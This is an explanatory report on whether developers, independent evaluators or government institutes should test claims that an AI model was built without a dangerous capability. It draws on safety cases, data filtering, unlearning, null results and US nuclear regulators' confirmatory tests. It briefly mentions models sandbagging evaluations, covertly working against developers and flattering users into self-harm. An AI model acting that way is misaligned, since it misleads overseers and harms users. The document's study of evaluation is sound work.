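# Who should test claims that an AI model was built without a dangerous capability: developers, independent laboratories or governments

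## What it means to credit a designed inability

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When a model fails these tests, the developer usually treats the failure as a reason to release it. A developer can also build a model so that it should fail, most simply by removing texts on the dangerous subject from its training data. A model has a *designed inability* when it lacks a capability because of how it was built. To *credit* the inability is to accept the developer's claim that it exists and, for that reason, ask for fewer other safeguards. It matters who ran the tests because the decision to credit an inability is only as reliable as the tests that support it.

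Suppose a developer has trained an open-weight language model, one whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone may download. The model has about 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. The developer says it filtered biological-weapons knowledge out of the training data, and it wants to publish the model with no further safeguard against biological misuse. Similar models exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and put them online. They trained some of the models on data from which they had removed text on dual-use biology, a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

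### Safety cases and inability arguments

A developer would set out such a claim in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It has four parts: objectives that define how safe is safe enough, arguments for why the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which all this holds. The scope is the difficult part for the filtered model, because it has to cover anyone, with whatever tools and further training they add. The reader assumes the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

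Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers update them from early development to decommissioning. Aviation, rail and defence also use them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and that critics think they can give false assurance.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer might make for an AI system's safety into four kinds, and illustrated them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he is committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or because a credible security manager says that it is safe (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if the developer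 publishes the model and removes every restriction. Control arguments require secured weights, which an open-weight developer gives up on release. Users can also train away a released model's good behaviour, which undermines trustworthiness arguments. The safety case for the filtered model therefore rests almost entirely on inability.

To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, testers first list the ways someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model. They then devise *proxy tasks*, safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the dangerous task either. One example from Clymer and colleagues is a set of questions about bioweapon development. Testers train the model on worked demonstrations of these tasks and test it again, because prompting alone may not reveal what it can do. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out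 the capability if it existed, that the model will stay incapable as people modify it after release, and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who would misuse it. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as potentially very strong, provided the model falls far short of being dangerous, but they expect the arguments to weaken as models become more capable. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities anyway.

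In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI provide a fill-in template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack capabilities. They break the risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who gets help with finding flaws in critical infrastructure. They turn each risk model into hacking exercises, with the pass mark set at the level of the next, more skilled class of attacker, and test the model both alone and with human help. The template also records *defeaters*, which are ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly, or a hostile state might have better training data than the testers.

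In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the web page that introduced the paper, the AI Security Institute adds its own caveat that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Doubts that hardly matter for a weak model then start to matter: whether the tests track the real capability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is deliberately underperforming. The developer then needs arguments about safeguards too. The filtered model should score far below any threshold on weapons biology, but a test of the model as published does not measure the margin that matters, which is the one left after a user has retrained the model or given it the missing papers.

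### Designed inability and inability found by testing

When testers look for a capability and do not find it, they have a *null result*. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or chosen the wrong tasks. A developer can prove that a capability exists by showing the model using it, but proving that it is absent requires the whole chain of premises above. An inability is *found by testing* when a null result is the only evidence for it.

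Designed inability adds a reason to expect the null result. If the filtered model never read how to modify a virus, it should fail questions about that, so weak testing becomes a less likely explanation for the failure. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a matching unfiltered model of the same size for comparison. Without it, nobody could have said whether the filter or the small size of the filtered model explained its poor scores.

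Designing a model to lack a dangerous capability does not remove the need to test it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. They also note that model cards, the summaries developers publish with their models, often omit how much data the developer filtered. An outsider who reads only that the developer filtered the data cannot tell whether the filtering was thorough.

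Testers also have to find out whether the capability is gone or only suppressed, usually by retraining the model a little. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each model 512 passages on the removed subject, about half a million tokens (word fragments), and measure how much comes back. They add that with far more data or computing, an attacker should expect partial recovery even from a model that never saw the subject. A sensible claim of inability therefore states how much computing, data and skill someone would need to restore what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted retraining up to a stated amount, which they call not very large in absolute terms. Stephen Casper, a co-author, gives no such limit in the University of Oxford's press release (2025), where he says the model "had no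 basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A regulator could credit the paper's version because it states its limits. The field does not seem to have a settled test, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists ways to confirm that removed knowledge cannot easily return among the priorities for research.

### Ways to build an inability

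Filtering removes documents from the training data before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues drew up a list of key terms from some 24,000 biology documents and kept any training document that contained fewer than two of those terms. A small classifier then judged the content of the rest and decided which to keep. Their stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. The pipeline took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. Labelling the data is harder. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that good labels are expensive at this scale, that harmful passages often sit inside harmless documents, and that larger models may learn more from the little that slips through. A filtered model can also use knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt, and *Understanding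 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, raises the same concern about models with search tools.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly on the dangerous subject but keeps its other abilities. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction when it processes dangerous text and holds them steady on other text. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that such methods adjust parameters that general knowledge also uses, and so tend to suppress the dangerous knowledge without removing it. Later training, even on unrelated text, can bring it back. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place and so does not create an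 inability.

A developer can also confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to one part of the network and then delete that part. Networks learn through small corrections, called gradients, that each training example makes to the parameters. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed steering those corrections so that chosen examples change only a reserved region of the network. Shilov and colleagues also switch that region off while the model trains on ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it, and set the region's parameters to zero at the end. This tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because dangerous text that nobody labelled still tends to end up in the reserved region. Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own removable module, so that a developer could train once and offer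 the virology module only to trusted customers. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to existing models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, known as experts. They add new experts, move the hazardous knowledge into them and remove them before release. Some of the knowledge stays in the other parameters, and they use a light round of unlearning to remove it, so their result still depends partly on the kind of method they criticise.

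Developers have less dangerous knowledge to remove from a narrow model. A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences never learns to guide a novice through laboratory work, so any danger it poses lies within its specialty. Developers have filtered training data there too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples: Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and ESM3-open's training data leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

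### What changes when someone credits the claim

A developer that serves a model through its own interface can screen questions and answers, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and guard the weights against theft. These safeguards cost money and annoy some users, and crediting a model with a designed inability is a reason to use fewer of them. O'Brien and colleagues describe the reverse happening in 2025, when Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, as a precaution, treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

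An open-weight model has fewer other safeguards to relax in exchange for a designed inability, because users can disable any filter that comes with the model and nobody can monitor them centrally. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the filtering work, adds that suppressing knowledge is plausibly effective only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Crediting the inability of the 7-billion-parameter model therefore means, in practice, letting the developer publish the model.

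Wrongly crediting an open-weight model with an inability is also hard to undo. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies stay in use whatever the developer does. Goemans and colleagues' template includes an emergency protocol for taking a failing system offline, but they accept that it would not work for an open model. Wrongly refusing credit is easier to correct, because the developer can come back with better tests.

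For some years developers had little need to design inability into their models, because the models failed the tests anyway. In early 2025 Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that models were starting to score very highly on the benchmarks, and quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who expected inability arguments to fail within a year. The Anthropic and OpenAI decisions followed within months. Once a leading general model has passed a danger threshold, its developer can no longer point to failed tests. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders by only six to twelve months. A developer who wants to publish a capable model and still claim that it cannot do a particular harm will have to remove that capability.

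### Four jobs and three candidates

The question of who should test covers four jobs that different people can do. Someone runs a test and reports the result, and someone may repeat it to see whether the result holds. Someone reviews whether the tests, even if accurate, support the conclusion. Someone also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Goemans and colleagues treat as a value judgement outside the safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe a process with no separate stage for repeating tests. The developer produces the safety case, an internal or external reviewer checks it and a decision-maker receives it, though a regulator is sometimes both reviewer and decision-maker.

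With the filtered model, a reviewer who only read the developer's evidence could notice that the developer never tested it with biology papers in the prompt, but would probably not notice that the retraining test used settings too weak to bring the knowledge back. Finding that flaw requires running the retraining again. When the authority that decides runs or commissions such a test itself, it is called a *confirmatory test*, a term from nuclear regulation.

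The developer, an independent evaluator or a government institute could do the testing. The developer has the training data, the model and the staff who built it. An independent evaluator is an organisation outside both the company and the state, such as the non-profit METR. A government institute is a state body that tests models, such as AISI or the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. A government institute is not necessarily the one that decides. For example, on its page about the inability template, AISI invites developers to try the template on real systems and asks them to get in touch if they do.

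## The arguments for each tester

A developer that wants credit for a designed inability has to prove it, but somebody else could run the tests. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer because it usually has more information, money and expertise than a regulator. If the evidence about the filtered 7-billion-parameter model is weak, the developer is not allowed to publish the model, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The same rule applies whether the tests were run by the developer, a laboratory it paid or a government body.

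Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a version of this for regulation, in which developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. These assumptions are largely the premises of Clymer and colleagues' inability argument. Outside experts would review the justifications without having to run any tests themselves, and development would stop if they found the justifications inadequate.

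*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into designing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and lets different bodies do different steps. In practice the steps are hard to separate. According to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues), whoever interprets a result may need to know in detail how the test was developed, and drawing out a capability by hand can take many rounds of adjustment on the model being tested.

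### The case for the developer alone

Even the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, does not say that developers should test alone. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside tests as useful in some circumstances to complement internal ones, but not to replace them. President Trump came closer when he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), but the voluntary accord he presented in September 2026 also encouraged companies to bring in an outside auditor. The case for developers testing alone therefore has to draw on arguments for giving them the leading role.

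The best argument for developers is that they know the model. The developer of the filtered model knows which terms were on its word list, which documents the classifier let through and what went wrong during training, so it can tell where leftover knowledge is likely to be. Buhl and colleagues add that some of this know-how may be hard to pass on even if the law required developers to share it. But the same people choose what to remove and what to test for, so a topic they forgot in the word list is likely to be missing from the test questions too. In a keynote described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, complained more broadly that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results.

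A defender of in-house testing can answer that a badly informed outsider would test the model less well than its developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and both are often difficult to get. But the developer could solve that problem by sharing them.

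A developer may also have to pay if its model does harm, which gives it a reason to test carefully. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a safety case after the event to judge whether a developer had been negligent. But liability is a weak guarantee against a biological attack. The victims would be third parties, their losses could far exceed what the company owns, and it would be hard to trace the attack to one open-weight model that a stranger had retrained. Fear of a lawsuit may even discourage a developer from looking hard, since a documented finding of danger is evidence against it. Supporters can reply that a court could also treat a failure to look as negligence, but the court would need to know what a careful developer would have done, and the field has no settled test for removed knowledge.

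Developers can also test faster. Their staff can test during training, without needing a contract or an introduction to the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept that longer outside evaluations take up employees' time and can disrupt release schedules. Thurnherr and colleagues would let the fastest organisation design a new test when harm could occur soon and no adequate test exists.

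But developers often create the hurry themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and AISI had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time can hardly design methods for the particular model or rerun a test that went wrong. The developer can reply that its rivals will not wait, but that is a reason to agree standard terms with evaluators in advance, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. The reply is also weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take it back once it is released.

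The remaining argument is about secrecy. Testing for a dangerous capability produces dangerous material, such as a list of questions that a weapon-maker would want answered, worked examples for retraining, and a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that if more people hold such material, an evaluator could leak ways round the safeguards, misuse the unrestricted model, or carry know-how from one company to a rival. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

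Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions can deal with most of this. They mention access through a controlled interface, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Plans to publish an open-weight model remove part of the difficulty, because the developer has little reason to withhold from a laboratory what it will soon release to everyone. The developer still has good reason to restrict the test material, and it may want to protect the training data.

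### The case for independent evaluators

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all leading AI companies to let outside organisations assess their models and practices from the inside. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Stephen Casper, who worked on the data-filtering experiments. They want such access in addition to other oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives evaluators the job of verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Apollo was concerned with models that covertly work against their developers, but the method also suits a claim such as "this model cannot regain virology with less than a stated amount of retraining".

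An independent evaluator is supposed to gain nothing from a pass. The signatories say the developer must not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business, or make any payment depend on the findings. These conditions remove the reward for a single favourable report, but an evaluator can still profit from a reputation for being lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe small organisations that depend on AI companies for contracts, staff who may still hold shares in a former employer, and assessors who might later take jobs at a company they assessed. They say research on financial auditing finds that such incentives bias results in management's favour.

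Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He says that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to put pressure on evaluators. The open letter offers a partial answer. Its signatories ask for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but neither would oblige a company to invite the same evaluator back. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes further and argues that outside evaluation as a whole has ended up helping the AI companies. That objection would apply to state testing too, since the paper counts AISI among the evaluators.

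Independent evaluators also bring different methods. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, expects them to borrow from fields such as cybersecurity and safety engineering, and thinks that a safety claim becomes more credible when several organisations reach the same conclusion using different methods. It also warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality, and that few people combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a subject such as virology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says that it is very difficult to make sure results hold outside the specific settings of the test. This problem affects every tester, and is arguably a reason to test in several settings.

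An evaluator's original ideas are of little use if it cannot try them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the tester can only ask the model questions and read its answers, from white-box access, where the tester can also examine the model's internal signals and retrain it. A laboratory with black-box access cannot find out whether retraining restores the filtered knowledge. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-4. To judge the model's risky capabilities reliably, ARC, the organisation from which METR grew, would have had to test the final version and retrain it itself. The developer of an open-weight model can easily solve this problem by sending the evaluator the weights before publishing them.

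Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, their independence and results can be hard to trust. For instance, a developer that saw the test questions beforehand could filter out only the knowledge they cover.

### The case for government institutes

Stein and colleagues argue for a state role in testing. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications, and looked at who designs the audit, collects the evidence and judges it. Public bodies did more when the information was sensitive, a company's claims were expensive to check, the risks were uncertain or third parties could be harmed. Aviation authorities are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect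 and judge the evidence, and the state only assesses the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to the model's internals. Private firms could do the simpler tests under public supervision. On this reasoning, the state would run the retraining test for the filtered model. Their cases describe who audits, but they did not measure whether the audits worked. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes them as advocates of public auditors with security clearances for tests that concern critical risks. The institutes themselves do not ask to do all the testing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United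 States, calls third-party evaluators "crucial".

Some information about weapons that would help a tester is secret. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, private organisations struggle to develop tests on a large scale with classified material, and in some areas they cannot use the most sensitive material at all. An institute could check the filtered model's word list against threats that officials know about and the developer does not. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating how much secrecy matters. Much of the work on biological tests needs no clearance, because a tester can measure how well a model explains a laboratory method, or helps when an experiment fails, without using secret information.

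Classified information still helps testers decide how strong an attacker to imitate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that information about what hostile states can do is classified, so testers without clearance have to guess. But neither the developer nor other scientists can check a secret test for mistakes.

A state could also use the law to require a developer to hand over the model and the training data before release, and to forbid the release if the tests went badly. Stein and colleagues want regulators to guarantee access and to connect audit results with enforcement. But a government institute does not automatically have such powers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that the American institute, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements, and argues that a review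 without consequences is not meaningful oversight. NPR reported that the document six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 signalled no federal regulation for the moment. Supporters of state testing can answer that a legislature could grant these powers, whereas a private evaluator would need the state's help to compel anyone.

A publicly funded institute doesn't depend on customers, so it loses no income when it fails a model. But it still isn't fully independent. If it gets its models through voluntary agreements, it needs the developers' goodwill, much as METR does. Governments also want their own industries to succeed. Hatheway cites the American policy of seeking "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and objects to a plan, reported in May 2026, for a working group of officials and executives to develop ways of vetting models. The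 executives would in effect help design the review of their own products. The best reply is probably that voters and legislators can at least hold a public institute to account, which they can't do with a private laboratory.

Staffing is a more practical objection. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit AI. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, which pays better than universities can. Stein and colleagues propose that the institutes concentrate on the most critical audits and build expertise by doing them.

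### Why a null result is weak evidence

Whoever tests the filtered model will probably report a null result, which is easy to overinterpret. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, so test results set a lower bound on its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot set an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the tester saw the model's best performance.

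Their example comes from cybersecurity. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project called Naptime gave the same model better surrounding software, and it exploited 71 per cent of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Nobody had changed the model, so the first score was far below what it could already do with better software.

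Barnett and Thiergart say that when the concern is misuse by people, a tester only has to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and does not have to find everything the model could do. That may be feasible for a model behind a company's interface, because the tester can use an unrestricted version and retrain it, while the attacker can do neither. Publishing the weights gives attackers essentially the same access as testers, and attackers have no deadline. A good laboratory may still find more than amateurs would, but it might not find more than a hostile state.

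Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to bring out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. It is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if the model had it, and how likely the tester was to report it.

### What a null report is worth

Let p be the probability, before any test, that the capability is absent. Let q be the chance that a test finds the capability if it is present, and r the chance that the tester reports the finding. Assume that tests never raise a false alarm. If the capability is absent, a null report is certain. If it is present, the tester finds and reports it with probability qr, so a null report arrives anyway with probability 1 − qr. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of absence after a null report is

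p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − qr)).

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and do not come from measurements on any real model. If p = 0.7, q = 0.8 and the tester always reports what it finds (r = 1), the result is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 0.92. If the tester reports only 60 per cent of its findings (r = 0.6), the result is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.52), or 0.82. The chance of wrongly crediting the model therefore rises from 8 to 18 per cent, even though the test is the same.

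Suppose a second tester always reports and has a q of 0.6. If its errors are independent of the first tester's, it has a 60 per cent chance of finding a capability that the first one missed. A null report from it then reduces the 0.2 in the first calculation to 0.2 × 0.4 and raises the probability of absence from 0.92 to 0.97. If the second tester instead misses everything that the first one missed, perhaps because both used the same question set, its null report leaves the probability at 0.92.

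| Tests, all with null reports | Probability that the capability is absent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| One test, q = 0.8, tester always reports | 0.92 |
| The same test, tester reports 60 per cent of findings | 0.82 |
| A test that never misses, tester reports 60 per cent of findings | 0.85 |
| The test with 60 per cent reporting, then an exact repeat by an honest tester | 0.92 |
| An honest test, then a second honest one (q = 0.6) with independent errors | 0.97 |
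| An honest test, then a second honest one that misses the same things | 0.92 |

A fallible test run by an honest tester is worth more here than a perfect test run by a tester that sometimes withholds its findings. The table also separates two services that the Frontier Model Forum lists among the uses of outside assessors. An honest outsider that repeats the developer's own test reveals a finding the developer withheld, but misses whatever that test can't detect. To find what the test missed, the outsider has to use a different method.

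The developer's strongest premise is its knowledge of the model, which the formula represents as a higher q. Liability enters the formula only through r, which it could raise or lower. The formula omits speed and secrecy, so it does not count the harm from a late release or a leaked list of weapons questions. Somebody who cares mainly about those harms could accept every number in the table and still prefer the developer.

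The argument for independent evaluators is that they have nothing to gain from a pass, so r is high, and that they use different methods, so their errors are independent. Both advantages are matters of degree. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in talks over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted no approval over the full text, that it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Such a disclosure helps because the formula assumes that readers cannot tell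 a suppressed finding from a null result, and readers who know about a major redaction can at least be suspicious.

A government institute's secret knowledge should raise q, and may make its errors more independent of the developer's. The institute also doesn't need customers, which affects r. Legal powers could improve both, since a tester with access to the weights and training data misses less, and one with a duty to report is less able to withhold what it finds. But the formula leaves out the power to stop a release. It gives a probability, and someone still has to decide whether 0.92 is high enough for a model that can't be withdrawn once it is released.

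Designed inability affects p, the regulator's confidence before any test that the model lacks the capability. If the filtering makes a regulator 90 per cent sure, one honest null report with q = 0.8 raises that to 98 per cent, whereas a regulator who starts at 50 per cent reaches only 83 per cent. In most cases, however, the regulator knows about the filtering only from the developer. If an evaluator or an institute tests the finished model but never looks at the training data, p still depends on the developer's word.

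## Nuclear regulators' own experiments

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has paid for its own safety experiments since the 1970s, including confirmatory tests of designs that the applicant had already tested. Companies' claims about those designs resemble the claim that an AI model was built without a dangerous capability. A company says that its reactor's design prevents overheating in certain accidents, and if the NRC accepts the claim, the company can rely on fewer pumps and emergency generators.

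### How the NRC got a research office

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants. In the early 1970s it got into a dispute about the accident that worried engineers most, in which a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes, and emergency systems have to flood the core before the fuel melts. Nobody had tested this on a full-sized reactor. The companies and the Commission relied on calculations in which the emergency water arrived in time. But when the Commission's contractors in Idaho ran small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the simulated core.

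The Commission argued that the result did not apply to real plants because the rig was too small and too different from them. It issued interim rules, then held public hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year. At the hearings, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, questioned the Commission's own experts, several of whom admitted doubts about the calculations. The Commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973.

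Congress split the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Reactor development went to a body that soon became part of the Department of Energy (DOE), and licensing went to the new NRC. Section 203 of the Act created the NRC's reactor licensing office, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) notes. Section 205 created a separate research office, which may carry out or commission any research the NRC considers necessary for licensing. NRC staff who doubted a calculation could now get an experiment done without asking the applicant or the officials responsible for developing reactors. The research office's current duties include experiments, computer codes and independent analyses, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*.

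The NRC also took over sponsorship of a much larger experiment in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, which had a small working reactor. From late 1978 researchers repeatedly simulated a broken pipe, and the fuel stayed cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. The result favoured the industry, so a regulator's experiments can reveal rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too lax.

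### The rule for crediting a new safety feature

Older American reactors need pumps to cool the core after an accident, and electricity to drive the pumps. In the 1980s designers proposed "passive" reactors that would use gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure instead. According to an NRC paper on these designs, the passive systems have no pumps, and their valves need only batteries, air pressure or a pressure difference in the pipe. The plants still contain pumps, but the designers class nearly all the powered systems as non-safety equipment, which doesn't have to meet the NRC's strictest standards.

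An applicant who wants credit for such a feature must satisfy a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.43(e). The regulation, published in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications for commercial power*, covers reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, and any that rely on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for safety. The applicant can satisfy it in either of two ways.

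On the first route the applicant has to demonstrate three things:

1. Each safety feature performs as claimed.
2. The effects that the features have on one another are acceptable.
3. Enough data exist to check the computer programs behind the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

For the first two, the applicant may use analysis, test programmes, operating experience or a combination. The other route is to test a prototype over the same range of conditions. eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* defines a prototype as a plant similar to the standard design "in all features and size", though it may have extra safety features to protect people during the tests. The NRC can also set conditions on the prototype's location and operation. An applicant therefore needs a prototype only if it can't make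 its case by the first route.

This rule does not require the NRC to test anything. The applicant must produce the evidence, and the NRC runs its own experiments under separate research powers that Congress gave it.

The rule's first condition applies easily to the filtered 7-billion-parameter model, since the developer would have to show that the filter works. The second would cover the filter together with anything that might undermine it, such as a search tool that fetches the papers the filter removed. The third, which has no settled counterpart in AI, would require the developer to show that its tests detect the capability when it is present, for example by running them on an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

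### The AP600 and AP1000 reactors

Westinghouse applied in 1992 for certification of the AP600, a passive reactor of about 600 megawatts, and in 2002 for a larger version, the AP1000. Both use the same emergency cooling sequence. When a pipe breaks and the reactor loses pressure, several tanks near the reactor empty into the vessel that holds the core. As they drain, relief valves open in four stages to release steam and lower the pressure further. Once the pressure is low enough, water runs in by gravity from a large storage tank inside the containment building. When that tank is empty, water that has collected at the bottom of the building flows back into the vessel.

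Only gravity drives the water from the large tank, so even a little excess pressure in the vessel holds it back. The fourth-stage valves therefore have to vent steam quickly. If the steam carries liquid water out with it, which engineers call entrainment, the pressure falls more slowly and the core loses water before more arrives.

Westinghouse tested the main parts separately, then tested the whole system in two scaled models that used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. SPES-2, in Italy, reproduced the plant's full height and pressure. APEX, the Advanced Plant Experiment at Oregon State University, was a quarter of the plant's height and ran at reduced pressure. *Confirmatory Testing Investigating Advanced Passive Plant Thermal-Hydraulics* (Welter, Bajorek and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 75 APEX tests were used in certifying the AP600. The NRC ran some of these itself after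 Westinghouse had finished using the rig.

The NRC also ran tests at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute's ROSA facility, which matched the plant's height and pressure. Shotkin and Kukita (1997) reviewed the results against the concerns that had prompted the tests. A key concern was whether gravity would move water as intended through a complicated network of pipes, in which one passive system can disturb another. Most of the tests simulated small breaks, which let the pressure fall slowly. Shotkin and Kukita identified events that suggested some processes could delay the opening of the relief valves or the flow from the large tank, and discussed the implications for the computer codes. The NRC certified the AP600 in 1999.

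The AP1000 has much the same geometry as the AP600, so most of the earlier analysis still applied. But its core is more powerful and makes more steam, which could carry out more water. In 2002 Oregon State rebuilt APEX with a stronger heater, larger tanks and wider pipes for the fourth-stage valves. From 2003 DOE paid for tests of design-basis accidents, which a plant must withstand to get a licence. The NRC's research office paid for eight tests of worse accidents, most of them with several failures at once. Those eight tests ran from June 2003 to July 2004, according to the NRC's full report, *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* (Welter, Bajorek and colleagues, 2005).

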